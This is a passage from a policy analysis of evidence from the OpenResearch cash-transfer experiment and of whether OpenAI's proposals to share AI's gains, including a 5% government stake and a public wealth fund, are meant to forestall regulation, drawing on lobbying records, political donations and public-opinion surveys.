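The largest benefits were also the shortest-lived. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found big improvements in stress, psychological distress and food security in the first year. The mental-health gains had disappeared by the second year, and by the end of the study recipients were no better able than the control group to meet their food needs. Life satisfaction also improved at first and then fell back, so a one-year experiment would have produced much more favorable results.

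Physical health did not improve, either in surveys or in blood tests for diabetes risk and cholesterol. The team could rule out an improvement of more than 0.02 standard deviations in its overall index, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of health to about the 51st. The result for deaths is much less informative, since the data are compatible with a fall of as much as 79%. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and used hospitals and dentists more, which could still improve their health later. In a newer revision, Miller and colleagues also report no effect on the health of participants' children.

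It is unclear why the early gains faded. People may get used to having more money. But the first year of payments, from November 2020 to October 2021, fell during the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have relieved more worry than it did later. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, argued in August 2026 that cash helps most when people's lives are disrupted, including by losing a job to AI. If that is right, someone who has just lost a job to AI would benefit more than the average participant did.

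### Political attitudes

The political results are the most relevant to Altman's larger argument, since he expects sharing the gains to keep society stable. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two groups, using repeated surveys and official records of voter registration and turnout. The team also held five rounds of long interviews.

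The $1,000 a month had no detectable effect on whether recipients voted or took part in politics in other ways, or on their views about economic policy. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones and tend to be more conservative about economic policy, and the researchers could rule out effects as large as those differences. Trust in government, polarisation and support for democracy did not change either. Almost every recipient interviewed said the cash had made no difference to their political participation.

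There were a few exceptions. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients thought better of their state's governor, especially in Illinois, although no governor was involved in the payments. They also felt about 2 points warmer, on a scale of 0 to 100, towards their own racial group and other racial groups. The researchers attribute this to good mood, which makes people feel better about whatever a survey asks them to rate. This is plausible, though recipients' gains in well-being had mostly faded by the second year.

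The other exception is awkward for supporters of UBI. Broockman and colleagues found some evidence that three years of payments with no work requirement led recipients to see work as more important, for themselves and for society, and to become slightly more supportive of requiring work in exchange for government help.

The study is good evidence against the simplest version of Altman's claim, that people with more money become more satisfied with the political system. But the money was a private gift, and OpenResearch points out that government payments may change political views because people credit the government for them. Finland may be an example. Its government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, and their voter turnout rose by about 3 percentage points. The Finnish payments also differed from OpenResearch's in that they replaced unemployment benefits and went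 only to people without work.

The experiment also tested a gain in income, whereas a labour backlash would come from people who had lost income or feared losing it. Paying a laid-off worker enough to prevent anger differs from making a poor worker better off. The experiment gave participants no shares, so it provides little evidence about Altman's idea that shareholders will welcome a company's success.

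### What critics and defenders make of it

Both sides mostly accept the numbers. Critics point to the fall in work and the lack of lasting gains. The Editors' *How "Effective" Is Guaranteed Income?* quotes the null results on health at length, and a commentary from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health-policy foundation, calls them "ultimately sobering". Sarah Miller, who led the health research, told Route Fifty (*Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health*, 2024) that guaranteed income is not the most effective way to narrow the health gap between rich and poor. Critics who care more about self-sufficiency can cite the 4.1-point fall in employment and the near-zero change in net worth. The 19th reported in 2024 that opponents in South Dakota, Idaho, Iowa and Arkansas had already won laws against local guaranteed-income programmes, partly on the grounds that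 payments discourage work.

Defenders emphasize that the fall in work was small. Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, against an average of 30, and their households still kept 72 cents of each extra dollar after the loss in earnings. In Ms. Magazine's *The Results of the Biggest Study on Guaranteed Income Programs*, poverty researcher Luke Shaefer rules out the idea that people given money will "just quit work altogether". OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024) stresses that recipients spent more on basic needs and on helping others, and had more freedom to choose where to live and which jobs to take. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that lower earnings reduced tax revenue by only about 4 cents per dollar paid out.

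Some defenders go further and argue that cash strengthens employment. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws that conclusion from a review of more than 40 American pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gives them some support, putting the average effect across 30 randomised pilots at a 0.8-point rise in employment. But only four of those pilots paid 500 people or more. OpenResearch ran a larger experiment than most and checked people's answers against employers' records, so its result deserves much more weight than one pilot in 30.

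The critics are right that the cash did not work as an investment, at least within three years, since it did not lead to better jobs, better health or more wealth. But it did work as income, as its defenders say, because people used it to buy things they wanted and free up time. Which result matters more depends partly on the future one expects. If AI takes away most of the market value of labour, as Altman predicts, a small fall in the number of people working will do society little harm. It would then be more worrying that the gains in well-being faded.

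### What the experiment could not test

The recipients knew that their payments would end after three years. People guaranteed an income for life might be more willing to leave a bad job for good, but also to spend years retraining. A permanent scheme could well have a larger effect on work, but a three-year study cannot show how much larger.

Participants were also unlike the people Altman worries about. They were young and poor, only a fifth had a bachelor's degree, and AI had not displaced them. Wages for low-paid workers were rising fast during the experiment, so most people who wanted a job could expect to find one. If a 50-year-old accountant lost an $80,000 salary to AI, $12,000 a year would replace 15% of it, and there might be no similar jobs to apply for.

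The pandemic makes the first-year improvements in stress and food security harder to interpret. It matters less for the study's overall findings, because it mainly affected the first year and the researchers gave most weight to data from 2022 and 2023.

The study's most serious limitation is its scale. A thousand recipients spread over 19 counties could not push up rents or wages. If every American adult got $12,000 a year, landlords might capture part of it through higher rents, and employers might have to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs. Paying 250 million adults would cost about $3 trillion a year. The people and companies funding this would change how they work, invest and vote, but the experiment did not include anyone in their position.

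## Whether sharing the gains is meant to head off regulation

OpenAI's critics suspect that the company talks about sharing the gains from AI in order to avoid regulation. This suspicion combines three claims: that Altman wants sharing to keep society stable, that he and OpenAI want it to prevent regulation, and that it would prevent regulation. Altman has openly made the first claim. The second is a guess about motive, and the third could be true or false whatever the motive is.

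In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman wrote that taxing companies and land to distribute wealth could make society "much less divisive", and that including everyone in the economy "produces a stable society". He predicted that politicians who adopted the plan early would become "enormously popular", and compared the moment to the Great Depression, when Franklin Roosevelt built a large safety net. This is a traditional argument for a welfare state, and it doesn't depend on leaving AI unregulated.

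### Motive and timing

OpenAI made both of its 2026 proposals at convenient moments. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, points out that OpenAI published its April paper on the day The New Yorker ran a long investigation into Altman's trustworthiness. News of the 5% offer came in July, when the public was worried about layoffs and OpenAI was planning to list its shares. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) places the talks in a period of rising political pressure. A company about to sell shares has an extra reason to fear new laws, because they could lower the price investors will pay.

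But the offer predates the pressure of that summer. Altman first pitched a stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to a NOTUS report summarised in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). Trump told reporters in June 2026 that if Americans could benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". Making AI more popular would presumably help prevent regulation, but the two aims are not the same.

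Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that changes as large as those in the April paper will not happen without a hard political fight, so publishing the proposals amounts to "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". On his reading, a company could look responsible by proposing distant reforms while it opposed the rules that legislators were considering. Leicht wanted the AI industry to put its lobbying money behind the reforms instead. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the paper is mostly marketing, and objects that the Public Wealth Fund would tie social programmes to the success of the AI industry.

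The best evidence against these readings is that Altman proposed a national dividend in 2017 and the American Equity Fund in 2021, years before any serious safety bill threatened OpenAI. Those proposals are hard to explain as a response to regulation, so Altman probably believes in sharing the gains. They are weaker evidence of why OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles its lobbying, wrote a paper about it in 2026, because companies often find their founders' sincere beliefs useful.

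The April paper also contains proposals that would constrain OpenAI. Its 20 ideas include audits of the most capable models, a system for reporting failures and near-misses to the authorities, and a formal say for workers in how employers use AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws and has often fought OpenAI, told Goldman that the paper was "a real improvement" on earlier ones. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, agreed with much of it but said she had heard it all in 2023 and 2024, and that the hard part was building mechanisms to carry it out. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* takes the proposals "with a grain of salt", since OpenAI profits if the economy adopts AI widely. But it supports the redistributive ideas and calls on lawmakers to hold the company to the values it has claimed.

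Salvaggio replies that OpenAI already had a chance to support such rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection at the largest AI developers. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a state making these rules, or to the details, rather than to the rules themselves. OpenAI's conduct since then gives some support to this more charitable explanation.

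### OpenAI's record on AI laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect AI developers from state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Under this kind of protection, called federal preemption, a national law or order stops states from enforcing their own rules on a subject. State legislatures were then considering more than 781 AI bills.

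Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's global affairs team, described a possible bargain to Insurance Journal (2025). Companies would voluntarily let a federal institute review their models, and in return the government could shield them from liability and from state rules. OpenAI therefore openly proposed to trade safety testing, rather than money for the public, for lighter regulation.

In August 2025, Lehane asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). California was then debating SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European code has real requirements, but a federal agreement could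 have been much weaker than the state law it replaced.

Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate SB 53's supporters, including Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in October 2025 that Encode's decision to side with Musk in court raised fair questions about its funding, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

By May 2026 the industry's push for a federal law was failing, and OpenAI had turned to the states, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). Lehane called the new approach "reverse federalism," in which enough large states pass similar laws to create a national standard without Congress. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315. The Illinois bill adds compulsory outside audits, and even Calvin was pleasantly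 surprised that OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI still wanted preemption, but its request was much narrower than the one it made in March 2025. It now wanted preemption only once a comprehensive federal framework existed, and only of state laws that cover the same severe risks.

The change can also be described less favorably. Gizmodo observed that OpenAI would have shaped the law it must obey in three of the largest Democratic states. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) warned states against "policy creep" beyond a short list of common requirements. In September OpenAI endorsed four more California safety bills. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) presents this as a way to protect large companies from competition, but it also reports that OpenAI wanted national rules to exempt start-ups, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

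OpenAI's recent conduct is therefore poor evidence of regulatory nihilism. But the three laws it supports deal mainly with catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and none would stop an employer from replacing its staff with AI. OpenAI can support them with little harm to its business of automating work, so its support is little guide to how it would react to a law that slowed automation. In its own proposals, the closest measures to such a law are a say for workers, proposed in April, and "workforce transparency measures", supported in the June agenda.

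OpenAI has also been much less specific about sharing wealth than about safety. The June agenda endorses three state safety measures by name. On tax reform and public wealth funds, it promises only to work with policymakers on a "more ambitious" agenda and names no bill or tax rate. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of the largest AI companies, Altman met him and agreed with some public ownership, but not 50%. Altman and Trump then indicated that they were working on a voluntary scheme, according to the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who developed the idea behind Sanders's bill. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they call the voluntary route a bribe to stall regulation.

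None of this shows that Trump has promised anything in return, and almost any company would rather give away 5% than lose 50%. Still, avoiding a compulsory tax is a more plausible motive for pursuing the offer in summer 2026 than avoiding safety laws that OpenAI already supports.

### Political donations by OpenAI's leaders

The strongest evidence of hostility to regulation is the personal donations of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network, backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, to oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. In September 2025 the couple gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which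 supports Trump, according to TechYes.

By June 2026 Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its best-known target was Alex Bores, the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Fortune (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million on the race, while groups that favour safety rules, including one that Anthropic backs, spent $19 million supporting Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take direction from either side. In July Leading the Future still had $31 million for the midterm elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

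On 1 June OpenAI said that it had never given money to a super PAC or a political campaign, and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". Business Insider's *OpenAI draws a line between the company and a cofounder's political donations* (2026) also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Jason Wolfe, who welcomed the statement but thought people "may still rightly be skeptical". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says Leading the Future was Lehane's idea, although Lehane has also denied that the group represents OpenAI.

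OpenAI's president helped to fund a campaign against Bores, the author of a law that OpenAI says it supports. The donations are not company policy, and it would be wrong to count them as OpenAI's lobbying. But a legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar law would probably pay more attention to the campaign against Bores than to OpenAI's policy agenda.

### When the government owns shares

Public ownership of AI companies could weaken regulation even if nobody intends it to. Nathan Sanders (no connection to the senator's office) and the security expert Bruce Schneier make this argument in their Guardian essay *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when their value rises, so it has a reason to remove regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and suppress competition. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires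 are open to public ownership because they expect favourable policy to be worth more to them than the shares they give up.

A larger public stake in AI companies creates a stronger incentive to oppose regulating them. If a new law cut the value of AI companies by 20%, the public fund in Senator Sanders's plan would lose $1.4 trillion of its estimated $7 trillion, and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $200, which voters would notice. If the government instead held only 5% of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion at the company's spring valuation, the same law would cost each adult less than $2 a year. That voluntary gift is too small to give voters much financial reason to oppose regulation, though officials who had negotiated it might still want to protect it.

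Sanders and Schneier point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies. They argue that the fund has not made those companies greener, and that dependence on oil has held Norway back from acting on climate change. Norway's record is more mixed than they suggest. It has charged its offshore oil industry for carbon emissions since 1991 and taxes oil profits at 78%, even though the state owns two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. But it still licenses new exploration, and has been much less willing to shrink the industry than to regulate how it operates. A government that owned AI shares might likewise accept safety audits but resist the limits on automation that a labour backlash would demand.

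Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the voting shares and board seats in Sanders's bill would bring control, and that an independent commission modelled on the Federal Reserve would protect the fund from political pressure. They expect a voluntary deal to produce non-voting shares or a claim on revenue, either of which a later president could cancel. On this view, Altman's approach would create the conflict of interest without providing control.

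Votes do give the public a way to restrain a company, but the commissioners would have to forgo some of the dividend each time they blocked a profitable product. Sanders and Schneier note that American public pension funds already face this choice, and usually put returns first because they have a legal duty to earn them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has the opposite worry, that a government with this much control would use AI for surveillance and censorship.

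Sanders and Schneier would rather tax AI companies and separately fund public AI models, such as Switzerland's Apertus. They mention taxes on data centres' energy use and on the text that AI models process. Taxes reduce the conflict but do not end it, because a government that relied on either of these would still lose money if people used less AI.

Altman's 2021 plan would move the conflict from the government to the voters, who would hold the shares. He acknowledged this danger in the essay, writing that strong government leadership would be needed to balance the desire for rising stock prices against protecting the environment and human rights. He did not explain how politicians would provide that leadership when 250 million shareholders could vote them out.

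### Whether payments would calm the opposition

No study described here has directly tested whether people who are promised a share of AI's profits still want to restrict AI. The closest evidence is research on what worried workers ask for.

Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, surveyed workers in Spain and ran an experiment that prompted some of them to think about new technology at work. Workers who worried about technology tended to want the government to slow it down, but showed little sign of wanting more compensation. Most Spanish workers, however, thought technology was good for their workplace, and few supported slowing it. The researchers collected their data before ChatGPT was released, when office workers had less to fear.

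In a newer experiment, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common task in their occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. If people respond to a threat to their jobs by wanting the threat removed, a dividend does not give them what they want.

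Battiston and colleagues' own results are slightly more favorable to Altman. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who had read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic message about AI raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by only 2.6. But every message, whatever its tone, slightly raised support for both regulation and redistribution. About 43% said they would sign a petition on the subject but only 3% did, so the opposition was broad but not yet very determined.

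Other surveys suggest that people want payments as well as regulation. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner found that Australians who feared losing work to technology supported basic income, taxes on technology companies and more training. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 Americans could choose as many policies as they liked. About 40% chose a dividend funded by taxing AI companies, 36% chose ending tax breaks for data centres, and 18% chose banning AI altogether. Senator Sanders also wants both. He has proposed a national moratorium on building data centres, as Common Dreams reports, alongside his plan for public ownership.

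The best evidence that compensation can soften a backlash comes from trade. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that President George W. Bush lost support between 2000 and 2004 in places where foreign competition had destroyed jobs. Bush lost less support where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. This government aid for displaced workers is more like OpenAI's proposed safety net, which would expand when AI causes job losses, than like a small payment to everyone. But Margalit measured votes for the president, not support for restricting trade.

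Many Americans would also prefer work to payments. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they want AI's profits shared but prefer a guaranteed job to a basic income. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) describes a global survey with a similar result. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, some people who preferred guaranteed jobs expected income without work to bring boredom and a loss of meaning. In July 2026 Data for Progress found that 59% of voters would tax AI companies to fund a UBI, but 74% would do so to create jobs. These findings fit the OpenResearch experiment, whose recipients may have come to value work more.

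Jobs are also only one reason people want AI regulated. Third Way, a centrist think tank, found that voters' highest priority was protecting victims of scams, deepfakes and other harmful AI content, which 89% supported. Safety standards for the most powerful models had 84% support. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of registered voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead over China. A yearly payment does not address a parent's worries about chatbots or help a pensioner tricked by a cloned voice.

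The industry's clearest defeats so far have been over data centres. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21% supported them. Local opposition has blocked or delayed projects, and opponents campaigning on local ballot measures in November 2026 cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

A national dividend is badly suited to reducing this kind of opposition, because people would receive it whether or not they accepted a data centre nearby. The sums are also too small at present. A 5% payout on OpenAI's proposed gift would be $8.50 a year at the spring valuation, which would not cover even one month if electricity bills rose by $10 a month. OpenAI's promise in its June agenda to pay its own way on energy is more relevant, as is its support for rules that make data centres cover the extra electricity costs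 they create. Here the company is trying to reduce opposition by accepting regulation.
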